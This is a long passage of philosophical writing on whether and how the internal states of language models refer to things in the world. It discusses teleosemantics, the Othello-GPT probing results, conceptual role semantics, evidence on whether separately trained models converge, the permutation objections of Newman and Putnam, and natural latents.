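The view explains less about a model's internal states. A vector that the model uses to produce and interpret the word "Paris" might share the word's reference, because the vector's role comes from how people use that word. But a model may also have states that respond to patterns nobody has named. Such a state can't inherit its reference from human use, so if it refers to anything, it must do so in some other way.

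## The view that training gives internal states their referents

When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, cells in the frog's eye fire and its tongue shoots out. Frogs have no language, so if the firing of these cells refers to anything, it hasn't inherited its referent from speakers. According to teleosemantics, an internal state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to carry information about. Ruth Millikan developed the theory with living things in mind, and some philosophers now apply it to neural networks, with training in place of natural selection.

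### The frog and the pellet

Carrying information is not enough for reference. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (2026), gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age, but nobody thinks they have content. Treating information as enough would also rule out error. The frog's cells fire at small pellets as well as at flies. If a state were about whatever sets it off, the frog's state would be about flies or pellets, and snapping at a pellet would not be a mistake.

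Selection makes mistakes possible. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but animals have hearts today because past hearts pumped blood. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that can't pump is defective. In the same way, frogs have these cells because the cells helped their ancestors catch flies. Pellets played no part in that history, so a cell that fires at a pellet misrepresents the pellet. A state needn't be right most of the time to represent something. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a predator detector may work best if it gives many false alarms, since missing one predator could be fatal.

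Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, takes up Nicholas Shea's view that learning from feedback, like evolution, gives states functions, because it reinforces behaviour that has led to good outcomes. Training a neural network resembles this kind of learning.

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by chance, an exact copy of a living person. Teleosemantics implies that this "Swampman" has states that refer to nothing, because it makes reference depend on history and he has none. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the same result for a language model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model. The two models would produce the same text, but only the trained one would have states that refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even a little further training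 would start to give the copy's states functions, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise allows content to arise once a system learns from feedback. Still, anyone who thinks that internally identical systems must have the same thoughts will see Swampman as a reason to reject the theory.

### Two conditions for a language model

In the version of their paper published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to refer to something:

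1. The state stands in appropriate causal and informational relations to the thing.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying this information.

Proponents of this view think text is enough to meet the first condition. The people who wrote a model's training text were in contact with the world, and what they wrote reflects it. For example, people tend to report events in the order they happened. The causal chain from the world to the model is indirect, but so is the chain from enriched uranium to most people, who know about it only from others.

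The second condition is harder to meet, because a model that learns to predict text seems to acquire only the function of predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this its proximate function. They argue that a model can also have ultimate functions, such as describing the world accurately, which it fulfils by predicting text, and they propose three ways it could acquire them.

The most straightforward case is training on human preferences. Suppose the judges who rank a model's answers always prefer the one with fewer falsehoods. Internal states that help the model give true answers then survive training because they carry information about the world. The model may still get things wrong, as the frog does. The argument covers only subjects on which the judges rewarded accuracy.

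Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a procedure as marginal as preference training determined whether states refer, since models owe most of their abilities to the earlier training on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and reference are separate matters, and that many simple organisms have states that refer. This is a good reply, but if preference training leaves a state unchanged, it is less obvious that the training has selected that state. A defender could say that selection can preserve a useful trait as well as produce one.

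The second way training could give internal states their referents is through prediction alone. People can describe a single situation with a huge number of different sentences, so a network can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the sentences. Training should therefore favour states that track the situation. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this argument tentatively, and mainly for narrow domains with strict rules.

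An experiment by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gives a reason for this caution. The researchers trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula that best fitted them differed for each of five samples of solar systems. The training on orbits had apparently selected only for what predicting positions required, and Kepler had already shown that one can predict orbits without knowing about forces.

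The third way is a task set in the prompt. A user might list some colour words with their coordinates in a colour space, then ask for the coordinates of another colour. The right answer depends on the colour, not just on which words usually follow which. The weights stay fixed, but some research suggests that a network can do a kind of learning as it processes such examples. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that this process selects patterns of activity that suit the task. This proposal stretches the idea of selection furthest, because the selected patterns last only while the prompt is in use.

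### Cameras and bodies

If a text-only model can meet both conditions, neither a camera nor a body is necessary for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither is sufficient. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions. Its states carry information about dogs, but Coelho Mollo and Millière see no clear reason why training would have selected those states for tracking dogs rather than for matching pictures with words. Another example is SayCan, which connects a language model to a robot. The language model breaks a request into steps, and a separate system carries them out. Since nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, its states have the same functions as before it was connected to the robot.

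The argument about SayCan is convincing, but the one about CLIP fits poorly with the argument from prediction. If tracking a situation helps a network predict text about it, tracking dogs should also help a network match pictures of dogs with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière only doubt that CLIP's states refer, but even that doubt may be too strong given their own principles.

In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss robot models trained on both perception and action, such as Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. Training keeps some of these models' internal states because they help the robot choose actions that bring about a certain result. If a state helps a gripper close on a cup, cups are part of the reason training kept that state. This doesn't mean that a system needs a body, but it provides a way to meet the second condition that depends much less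 on what people have written.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares where the players placed their discs. It doesn't show the current colour of any disc, although the legal moves depend on those colours.

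Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on such lists, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network has 25 million parameters, was trained on sequences of random legal moves, and predicts legal moves more than 99% of the time. It also succeeded on branches of the game that were missing from its training data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as evidence that the network hadn't simply memorised games.

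To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that the probes were wrong about 1.7% of the squares, compared with 26.2% for a network with random weights. But these probes were themselves small neural networks, and simpler linear probes did poorly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked well when trained to label discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The network was apparently recording whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

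A probe can show that a network's activity carries information, but not that the network uses it. Nanda and colleagues therefore changed the activity so that one disc switched from "yours" to "mine", and the network's predictions shifted to fit the altered board. Yuan and Søgaard later trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

Othello-GPT is a good candidate for meeting both conditions. Its activity carries information about the position, and the intervention shows that its predictions depend on that activity. Training rewarded only correct predictions, so it probably shaped these states because keeping track of the discs helped the network predict moves. Nobody told the network what a board was or rated its answers. But the states might still be about any of three things:

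- the position on the board
- the set of legal moves
- patterns in the text of the move lists

Vafa and colleagues provide evidence for the second. They randomly assigned each board position a 0 or a 1, trained networks on a small sample of these assignments, and examined the networks' answers for other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, and should often give different answers for different positions. On these two tests, where 1 is a perfect score, the type of network used in language models scored 0.70 and 0.62 after training on Othello. The same type of network without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The Othello-trained networks were especially likely to treat two positions alike if the same moves were legal in both.

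In another test, Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board. It often got some squares wrong, but even then the legal moves on its board frequently matched those on the real one. They say the network recovers "enough of" the board to work out the next move.

These results weaken the case for a complete internal board, but they don't show that the network represents only legal moves. They concern what a network does with a new task, whereas in teleosemantics what a state is about depends on what it did during the original training. In that training, the colours of the discs were an intermediate step in working out the legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to predict moves, so earlier states could be about discs and later ones about moves. But where a disc made no difference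 to the legal moves, training did little to make the network record it correctly.

The third possibility is harder to exclude, because the moves determine the position. Any state that carries information about the position also carries information about the list of moves. The position on the board differs from the one the list implies only if the list is wrong. If two people played a game and the scorekeeper wrote down the wrong square, the network's state would match the list and not the board on the table. The network was trained on random sequences of moves that nobody had played, so no physical board could have helped to select its states.

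At most, then, the states are about positions in the abstract game. This goes beyond the text in one respect, because whether the network has a position right depends on the rules of Othello, not on how often a given string of moves occurs. *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?* (2025) reports that a model trained on board images as well as moves performed better and was harder to mislead. The images may have made the model's record of the board more reliable, but if they also came from move lists, they wouldn't connect that record to any physical board.

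### Fly, food or small dark thing

The frog's state might be about flies, food or small dark moving things, since all three were usually present when a frog's ancestor caught something. As Williams explains, Shea chooses among them by asking what kept the behaviour going. Frogs snap at little black flying things, but the habit survived because those things were usually flies, or nutritious. On Shea's account, the state therefore doesn't represent the thing as small and dark, whereas on Neander's those features are part of what it represents.

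Shea's test doesn't decide between "fly" and "food", since frogs benefited from flies because flies were food. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such worries about exact content misguided. They treat theories of representation as scientific theories, meant to explain how a system succeeds and fails. A biologist can explain why a frog starves among pellets without choosing between "fly" and "food".

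This is reasonable for frogs, but it leaves part of the qua problem unsolved. Like the teacher's lessons with Rex, training can separate dogs from mammals but not from undetached dog parts, because confusing dogs with their parts would never reduce the model's accuracy. The theory therefore rules out more candidates than causal contact does, but only when confusing one candidate with another would affect the system's success.

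### Text or world

It is similarly hard to tell whether a text-only model's states refer to text or to the world, because true statements are often also the most probable ones. Williams separates the two with an example in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model asked for the capital still answers "Warsaw". That answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

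Williams uses the model's training to determine which task it has. Training on prediction alone would never have penalised the model for producing a common falsehood, so it sets the standard that text be probable, whereas training on human preferences can set the standard that text be true. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree about human preferences, but think training on prediction alone can sometimes select for states that track the world.

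Using human raters doesn't completely remove the difficulty, since raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would also approve of "Warsaw". A critic could say that the model's states are about what raters believe. The best reply is to apply Shea's test again by asking why the raters approved. If they usually approved of answers about capitals because the answers were true, the truth helps to explain why training kept the states. If the raters shared a false belief, or preferred a confident tone, training selected for answers that fit the belief or had that tone. A model's states might therefore be about the world on some subjects and about people's opinions on others.

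### A link borrowed from raters

Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics works for frogs because they are already in contact with the world. A frog's survival depends on the flies that its internal state is about. But a language model learns from text, and training selects it for producing text that people find adequate. Raters compare each answer with their own beliefs, even if they may care about the facts, and the model receives only a score. In Cojocariu's view, the model's link to the world therefore comes from the raters.

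Cojocariu also objects to treating the model's causal history as if it were the frog's contact with flies. When the fly goes away, the frog's cells stop responding. Fires helped shape a model's states through people who wrote about fire, but no fire now controls those states. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. For them, "outside" soon means a place where they can't breathe, but the model keeps recommending a walk outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

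The argument about raters also applies to sniffer dogs, where it gives the wrong result. A handler sets the dog's standard of success by rewarding it for finding drugs, which are of no use to the dog, yet the dog's states can still be about the smell of the drugs. Also, not every reward comes from a rater. If a program runs the code that a model writes and rewards the model only when the code works, success depends on what the computer does, not on anyone's opinion of the text.

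The argument about contact is stronger, because the dog smells the drugs, while a text-only model has no contact with most of the things it writes about. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that most people have never had contact with enriched uranium either, yet can refer to it. Cojocariu could reply that people have had contact with many other things, and that this contact supports what they learn from testimony. The two sides would then disagree about which causal relations are "appropriate" in the first condition, and the theory's success with frogs doesn't settle that.

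The Mars example is less of a problem for this view than it seems. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars, but such a map is still a map of Earth. The model gives the settlers bad advice because it hasn't tracked their new surroundings, but its states can still be about the old ones.

### Whether concepts are needed anywhere

The frog doesn't need the concept of a fly for its state to be about flies, and natural selection has no concepts at all. But selection can give a state content only if the rest of the system already uses the state in an organised way, and *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that this assumes a system that uses content. A defender of teleosemantics could reply that a nerve connecting the eye to the tongue is organised enough and needs no content to move the tongue. The objection is stronger against teleosemantics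 as an account of how representation first arose than as an account of what a given state represents.

Whether a language model's internal states can get their referents without concepts supplied in advance depends on the kind of training. Raters need concepts to judge whether an answer about Poland is true. Their scores don't transfer those concepts to the model, but the concepts help determine which states training preserves, so Taddeo and Floridi would probably say that training on such scores violates their zero semantic commitment condition. Othello-GPT had no raters. Someone with the concept of a legal move had to write the program that generated its games, but a record of a natural process could in principle provide the same kind of training without anyone having the relevant concept.

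Coelho Mollo and Millière reason that if selection, rather than a human concept, determines what a state is about, some contents may match no human concept. In their 2026 post, they call such contents "alien" and attribute them to training and standards of success that differ greatly from ours.

Researchers first looked for black and white discs in Othello-GPT's internal states, but the network turned out to sort discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move. People can easily understand that distinction, though results from Vafa and colleagues suggest that some networks group together positions with the same legal moves, a category people have no word for. A state that researchers label "dog" could likewise be about something that only roughly coincides with dogs. The word "dog" in the model's output might still refer to dogs, because it gets its reference from human speakers,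 even if the state that helped produce it refers to something else.

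## The view that relations among internal states are enough

Some internal states seem to get their meaning from their relations to other states. A state for Tuesday leads to thoughts of Monday and Wednesday, and to the conclusion that the weekend is some way off. It is hard to see what else could make it a state for Tuesday, since Tuesdays don't look or sound different from Thursdays. On this view, all states get their meaning this way, including states for dogs and cities. A state that matches no human word would also have a meaning, because it too is related to other states.

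Some defenders claim only that relations among internal states are enough for meaning, and leave reference aside. Others add that the whole network of states matches only one part of the world, and that this match determines what each state refers to.

### Meaning as conceptual role

Conceptual role semantics is the theory that a state's meaning consists in its relations to a system's other states, such as the inferences that lead to it and the inferences it supports. The theory can explain words that are difficult for causal theories, such as "and", whose meaning may lie entirely in the inferences it allows, and "unicorn", which can mean something even though there are no unicorns. It also explains how a tourist can have conflicting beliefs about Mont Blanc without being irrational, because the beliefs involve two states with different roles.

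Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply the theory to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, arguing that these models probably capture important aspects of meaning in a way that resembles human thought. Since roles consist of relations between internal states, we have to examine how a model's states relate to one another to learn what they mean. We can't infer their meaning from the model's architecture, training data and objective. If this is right, the fact that a model learned only to predict words doesn't show that its states have no meaning.

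Critics often object that the theory makes meanings too hard to share. If every relation contributes to a state's meaning, two people who disagree about whether dogs can feel shame have different concepts of a dog. Defenders usually reply that similar roles are enough for shared meaning. They then need ways to compare roles in different systems, and research on whether separately trained models converge provides some.

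Putnam's Twin Earth is a harder case for the view that roles determine reference, because "water" had the same role on both planets but different referents. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they don't claim that roles determine reference.

### From roles to referents

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns the relation between words and the world. Søgaard then finds five positions in the debate:

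- Language models have only syntax, as Searle and Bender and Koller argued.
- They have inferential but not referential semantics, which is where Søgaard places Piantadosi and Hill.
- They have both, because the structure of their internal states resembles the structure of what words refer to.
- They have both, because their words belong to chains of communication between people.
- Only chatbots that have learned from human feedback can have referential semantics.

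Søgaard supports structural resemblance by pointing to bilingual dictionaries that researchers have extracted without using any translations. Word vectors learned from English text and those learned from text in another language form patterns similar enough for an algorithm to align them and identify which words correspond. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only relations within text.

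The argument doesn't establish that the vectors refer to anything. If English and Finnish speakers write about similar things, the relations within their texts will be similar, and an algorithm could match the two sets of vectors even if neither referred to anything. Søgaard partly allows for this by distinguishing weak referential semantics, a link to some other representation of the world, from strong referential semantics, a link to the world itself. The dictionaries are evidence for the weak kind, but a link from one representation to another is not enough for referential grounding.

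Søgaard's own position combines internal structure with chains of communication. Structure may more naturally fix the meanings of colour words, and communication the reference of names. In one argument against relying on communication alone, Søgaard imagines two models that learn from the same text but start with different random weights. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it associates slamming with doors and the other because it associates Benny with doors. Their words have the same history, yet the first model seems to understand the sentence better. This is a good point about understanding, but a defender of inherited reference can say that "door" refers to doors in both outputs.

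For structure to fix reference, the network must also have only one good match. The order of the days allows seven, because we can shift every state round the week by any number of days, so that the state for Monday stands for Tuesday, for example, and each day still follows the right neighbour. If we add that people work on five consecutive days and rest on two, only one match remains. Larger networks should generally have fewer such symmetries. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment by Aho and colleagues in which a program had to pair two new words with two new images by comparing their similarities to things it already knew. It was right about 80% of the time when it knew 21 word-image pairs and about 90% when it knew 83.

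### Whether separately trained models converge

The most striking evidence concerns embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, called an embedding. Two such models usually give the same text unrelated vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a program that translates one model's embeddings into another's. Its training data contained a million embeddings from each model, but the two sets came from different passages, so it never included two embeddings of the same text.

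The translator learned by passing both sets of embeddings through a shared intermediate space. Training rewarded it when another network couldn't distinguish its translations from the target model's real embeddings. It also had to recover the original embedding after translating it there and back, and to preserve the similarities between texts. When Jha and colleagues removed the similarity requirement from one translator, it did no better than chance at finding the right text.

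With passages like those used in training, the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. This suggests that a pattern of relations can be distinctive enough to have only one good match. But training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. On medical records, the success rate ranged from 1% to 60% when the two models were built on different underlying networks. It ranged from almost zero to 72% when one of the models was CLIP, which had also learned from images. Vec2vec also needed a lot of data. With only 10,000 embeddings from one of the models, it found the right match about 1% of the time.

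All of these models had learned from human writing, so their similarity could come from the writing. Comparing models of text with models of images is a better test. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model, then counted how many image-caption pairs the two lists shared. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

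Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the arrangement of all the items at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that such scores can rise for reasons unrelated to shared structure. Larger models have longer vectors, which score higher even when they are unrelated. They also have more layers, which gives more chances of a high score because researchers usually report the best score from any pair of layers. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffled which caption went with which image and used the resulting scores as a baseline. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, whereas the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which things are near which, but not on the distances between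 them.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA similarity score of 0.864 between language models with random, untrained weights, compared with 0.612 between trained models. If a shared architecture can produce a score that high without any learning, a high score doesn't by itself show that two models have learned the same structure in the world.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also question the evidence from shared neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. When they increased the collection to 15 million, the average overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in the vision model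 and the ten in the language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed well, with overlaps between 35% and 62%.

The overlap between text and images stayed stable when the lists grew with the collection, so that they always contained the nearest 1% of items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing descriptions don't fully explain the difference. Many recent language models were no closer to the vision models than the original trend predicted.

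Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that some of these studies seem to conflict because their tests differ in strictness. Looking for ten neighbours among millions compares the models at a much finer scale than looking for ten among a thousand, so the lower score doesn't contradict the earlier agreement. They also argue that the correction Gröger and colleagues applied can remove a real trend in CKA, because it corrects the best score from many pairs of layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, more capable language models still tended to score higher. They conclude that convergence in the overall arrangement remains an open question.

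*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement about relations from agreement about distances. It reports that models agree on relations across the whole collection, as measured by the network of shortest links that connects every item. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared were between nearest neighbours, so the agreement across the whole collection mostly repeats the local agreement.

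There is good evidence that models share broad categories, but fixing reference may take more than that. If two models' internal states match only in placing dogs and wolves near each other and far from cars, that match doesn't determine which state is about dogs and which is about wolves. Even a complete match would leave open what the states refer to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* objects that the Platonic hypothesis has no criterion for fixing content, so a spurious correlation could be mistaken for representation.

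### Relations with the right causes

Ramidi and Scharp accept that models of text, images, sound and brain activity share a structure, but they deny that this structure must reflect fundamental reality. They give the example of the word "dragon", whose vector in an English model lies near those for "serpent" and "monster". In a Portuguese model, the vector for the corresponding word lies near the translations of those words, and image models group dragons in much the same way. The example also counts against treating shared structure as reference, because different models' representations can match as closely for dragons, which don't exist, as for dogs.

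Ramidi and Scharp draw on an earlier suggestion of Søgaard's to explain why text and images share a structure. People describing a hiking trip are likely to use the words "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together, because these things occur together in their experience. Photographs of hiking trips show the same combinations. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that a model's words have their meanings because patterns among words correspond to patterns among things and are "caused in the right way".

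They apply this to Bender and Koller's octopus. If the octopus had a camera, it could learn to represent images, search for a transformation that lines up its image vectors with the islanders' words, and produce a picture of a coconut without ever having seen one. It could plausibly learn a good deal about coconuts this way. But it can learn what the words refer to only if its image vectors already refer to something. Ramidi and Scharp would say that the vectors refer because of how the world causes images, so relations alone aren't enough.

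Relations also have a supporting role in Rhee's account. Rhee objects to "referential atomism", which treats reference as a link between one word and one thing. People refer to Paris using what Rhee calls a referential profile, a structured set of abilities to describe the city, distinguish it from other things, draw inferences about it and correct mistakes. Two people can talk about the same city even if one thinks of the Louvre and the other of a childhood trip, because each can accept that it isn't the capital of Germany and that Paris, Texas, is somewhere else.

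A language model has never visited Paris, but people's writing contains traces of how they use and correct the word "Paris". Rhee argues that training turns these traces into stable numerical relations, and that the surrounding text determines which of them the model uses. The model needs different information after "The Louvre is located in" than after "Paris, Texas". This account explains how a model can use a name appropriately, which the name's history alone doesn't explain. However, Rhee says that relational structure is the medium of reference and not a substitute for it. The connection to Paris still comes from the people who wrote about the city.

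### Newman's objection

Both accounts add causes or human practices to the relations. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman gave a reason to think that some such addition is unavoidable. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know the structure of the physical world but not what has that structure. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about the physical world.

Suppose a system has three states, A, B and C, in that order. We want to know what they refer to, and all we have to go on is that their referents have the same structure. Take a teapot, the Moon and Napoleon's hat. We can match A with the teapot, B with the Moon and C with the hat, and define a relation that holds in exactly these cases:

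- between the teapot and the Moon
- between the teapot and the hat
- between the Moon and the hat

In logic, any list of pairs counts as a relation, so the three objects have the same structure as the three states. So do any other three objects, and each set of three can be matched with the states in six ways. "Something has this structure" is true whenever there are at least three things, so we learn from it only that there are at least that many.

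A richer structure doesn't settle what the internal states refer to. Suppose a model has 50,000 vectors with precise distances between them. We can match each vector with a different grain of sand and define the "distance" between two grains as the distance between their vectors. The grains then have exactly the same pattern of distances as the vectors.

Søgaard replies that Newman's objection doesn't apply to language models. The distance between vectors is a fixed measure, not an invented one, and Søgaard requires the relations in a model's representation of the world to be ones that people can interpret. But fixing the measure inside the model doesn't prevent Newman from inventing a relation among the grains of sand. Requiring interpretable relations does exclude that invented relation, but it makes human interpreters part of what determines reference, which Taddeo and Floridi's zero semantic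 commitment condition forbids.

The reply works much better for matches between models. An image model has its own fixed measure of distance, so finding the same pattern in a language model's vectors is a real discovery. But this connects the words only to the image model. To extend the match to the world, we have to say which relation among things the distances correspond to. For example, the distances between a model's vectors for cities might correspond to distances on the ground or to travel times by train. The structure of the vectors doesn't determine which relation to choose, but once we choose one, it is a substantial question whether the model matches it.

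Søgaard also appeals to Shea's requirement that a structural match help explain the system's success. If a model answers questions about train journeys correctly because its vectors reflect travel times, that is a good reason to say the vectors represent travel times. But with this requirement, the account depends on how the system uses the match, much as teleosemantics depends on what training selected a state to do.

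### Putnam's permutations and Lewis's reply

Hilary Putnam extended this kind of doubt to a complete theory of the world. His permutation argument shows that even if all of a system's sentences are true, there are many things each word could refer to.

Suppose Rex is barking. Now reinterpret the language by swapping Rex with the Eiffel Tower and leaving everything else where it is:

1. "Rex" now refers to the Eiffel Tower, and "the Eiffel Tower" refers to Rex.
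2. "Barks" now applies to the Eiffel Tower and to every barking thing except Rex.
3. "Rex barks" is still true, because "Rex" refers to the Eiffel Tower and "barks" applies to it.
4. If we adjust every other word in the same way, every true sentence stays true and every false one stays false. Every valid inference also stays valid.

So neither the truth of the sentences nor the logical relations between them can determine that "Rex" refers to Rex. The same is true of a network of internal states.

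An obvious reply is that Rex, and not the Eiffel Tower, caused people to use the name "Rex". Putnam answered that we could also reinterpret the word "cause", so a theory of causation only adds more sentences to reinterpret. Many philosophers find this unconvincing. Causal theorists claim that the causal connection itself fixes the reference, not a sentence about it, and that connection exists however we interpret the word "cause".

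In the 1980s, David Lewis made the same point about a different constraint. He held that some properties are more natural than others. Things that share a natural property resemble one another, and such properties figure in the laws of nature. Barking is far more natural than being either the Eiffel Tower or a barking thing other than Rex, though it isn't perfectly natural. Lewis held that the correct interpretation best combines fitting how people use their words with assigning those words natural referents. The permuted interpretation fits people's use just as well, but the properties it assigns are less natural.

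We can't measure naturalness just by the length of a definition. Ramidi and Scharp use a version of Nelson Goodman's example in which something is "grue" if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. "Bleen" reverses the colours. "Grue" looks artificial to us, but someone who began with "grue" and "bleen" would need the complicated definition for "green". Lewis therefore has to say that the world itself makes green more natural than grue. Ramidi and Scharp conclude instead that many of our own categories may be grue-like compared with whatever is fundamental.

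If Lewis is right, reference needs more than relations among internal states, but it doesn't need concepts supplied in advance, because some properties are natural whether or not anyone has a concept of them. His reply works much better for ruling out the Eiffel Tower than for choosing between dogs and mammals, since both categories are natural enough to be useful in biology.

Machine learning has a similar problem with latents, the hidden variables that explain a set of data. The data alone can't identify the true latents, because they can always be scrambled into different variables that fit the data equally well. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) start from this known result and ask whether a preference for simple solutions could help a network find the true latents.

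With only one task, a preference for simplicity does not lead the network to recover the latents, because solving the task directly is never more complex. With many tasks, it may be simpler overall to recover the latents once and reuse them. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a network with this preference will recover the true latents. Like Lewis, they rely on something besides fit with the data. But they also show that the result depends on the network's architecture, so what is simple for one network may be complicated for another, just as "green" is complicated for someone who thinks in terms of "grue".

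### When two agents must share a variable

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that explain the same observations using different latents. They ask the more limited question of when one agent can be certain that the other's latent contains its own.

They call the agents Alice and Bob. Both observe X₁ and X₂ and agree on how probable every combination of values is. Each has a latent that accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent, Λ, is natural if it meets two conditions:

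- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Someone who knows Λ can't learn anything more about X₂ from X₁.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two separate regions of the gas. We can work out the temperature from either one, and once we know it, learning X₁ gives us almost no further information about X₂.

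The theorem says that Λ is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent, whichever mediating latent Bob uses, if and only if Λ is natural. The proof has two parts:

1. Suppose Λ is natural. Then X₁ and X₂ both contain full information about it. Bob's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share, so it must contain that information too.
2. Suppose Λ is a function of every latent that Bob could use. Bob could simply use X₁ as a latent, because once he knows X₁, X₂ can't tell him any more about it. He could also use X₂. So Λ must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is redundancy.

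For example, let s, u and v be independent random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let X₁ = (s, u) and X₂ = (s, v). Alice uses s as her latent. Given s, X₁ varies only with u and X₂ only with v. Since u and v are independent, s meets the mediation condition. It also meets the redundancy condition, because s is the first entry of both X₁ and X₂ and so can be read from either one. Therefore s is natural.

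Bob might use (s, u) as his latent. This also mediates, and he can recover s by ignoring u. Or he might store u and a bit that records whether s and u are equal. Neither of these bits is s, but together they determine it. For example, if u is 1 and the other bit shows that s and u differ, s must be 0.

Suppose instead that Alice had used (s, u) and Bob had used s. Alice's latent would still mediate between X₁ and X₂, but it would fail the redundancy condition because X₂ contains no information about u. Bob could not work out the value of u from his latent. Neither of them could use u alone, because it would not mediate: X₁ and X₂ would still share s.

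The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine tossing a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and noting whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two batches almost always give the same answer. The coin's bias accounts for the dependence between them, so by the theorem the bias must nearly determine which side is more common. The remaining uncertainty is at most about 0.12 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss.

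If many things people think about are natural latents, this could help explain why separately trained systems converge. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited capacity will tend to store natural latents, because they are the smallest variables that account for what different observations share. They also note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so babies must rule out most possible referents before they hear the word. The theorem doesn't prove that babies or neural networks narrow down referents by finding natural latents. Some sets of observations have no natural latent, even approximately.

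The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the same observables and divide them into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separate in space or time, and dividing them that way might not require any concepts, but the theorem doesn't explain how the agents come to agree on the division.

Most importantly, the theorem is about translation between agents, not reference to the world. It doesn't depend on what produces the observations. Suppose Alice lives on Earth and Bob on Twin Earth, and their observations of the liquid in the rivers follow the same probabilities. If Alice's latent for the liquid is natural, she can express it in terms of Bob's. But if Putnam is right, her latent refers to H₂O and his refers to XYZ.

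A shared world would remove this difference but leave some ambiguity. Two natural latents for the same observations always determine each other, so the theorem treats them as equivalent. The presence of a rabbit and the presence of an undetached rabbit part also determine each other, so even a perfect translation between Alice and Bob would not settle Quine's question of whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part."

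## Do neural networks single out items before describing them?

If reference can begin before description, as the causal view holds, a system needs an internal mark that picks out an item without describing it. Pylyshyn proposed that people have such marks, which he called visual indexes. Researchers can look for them directly in a neural network because they can read and change its internal states.

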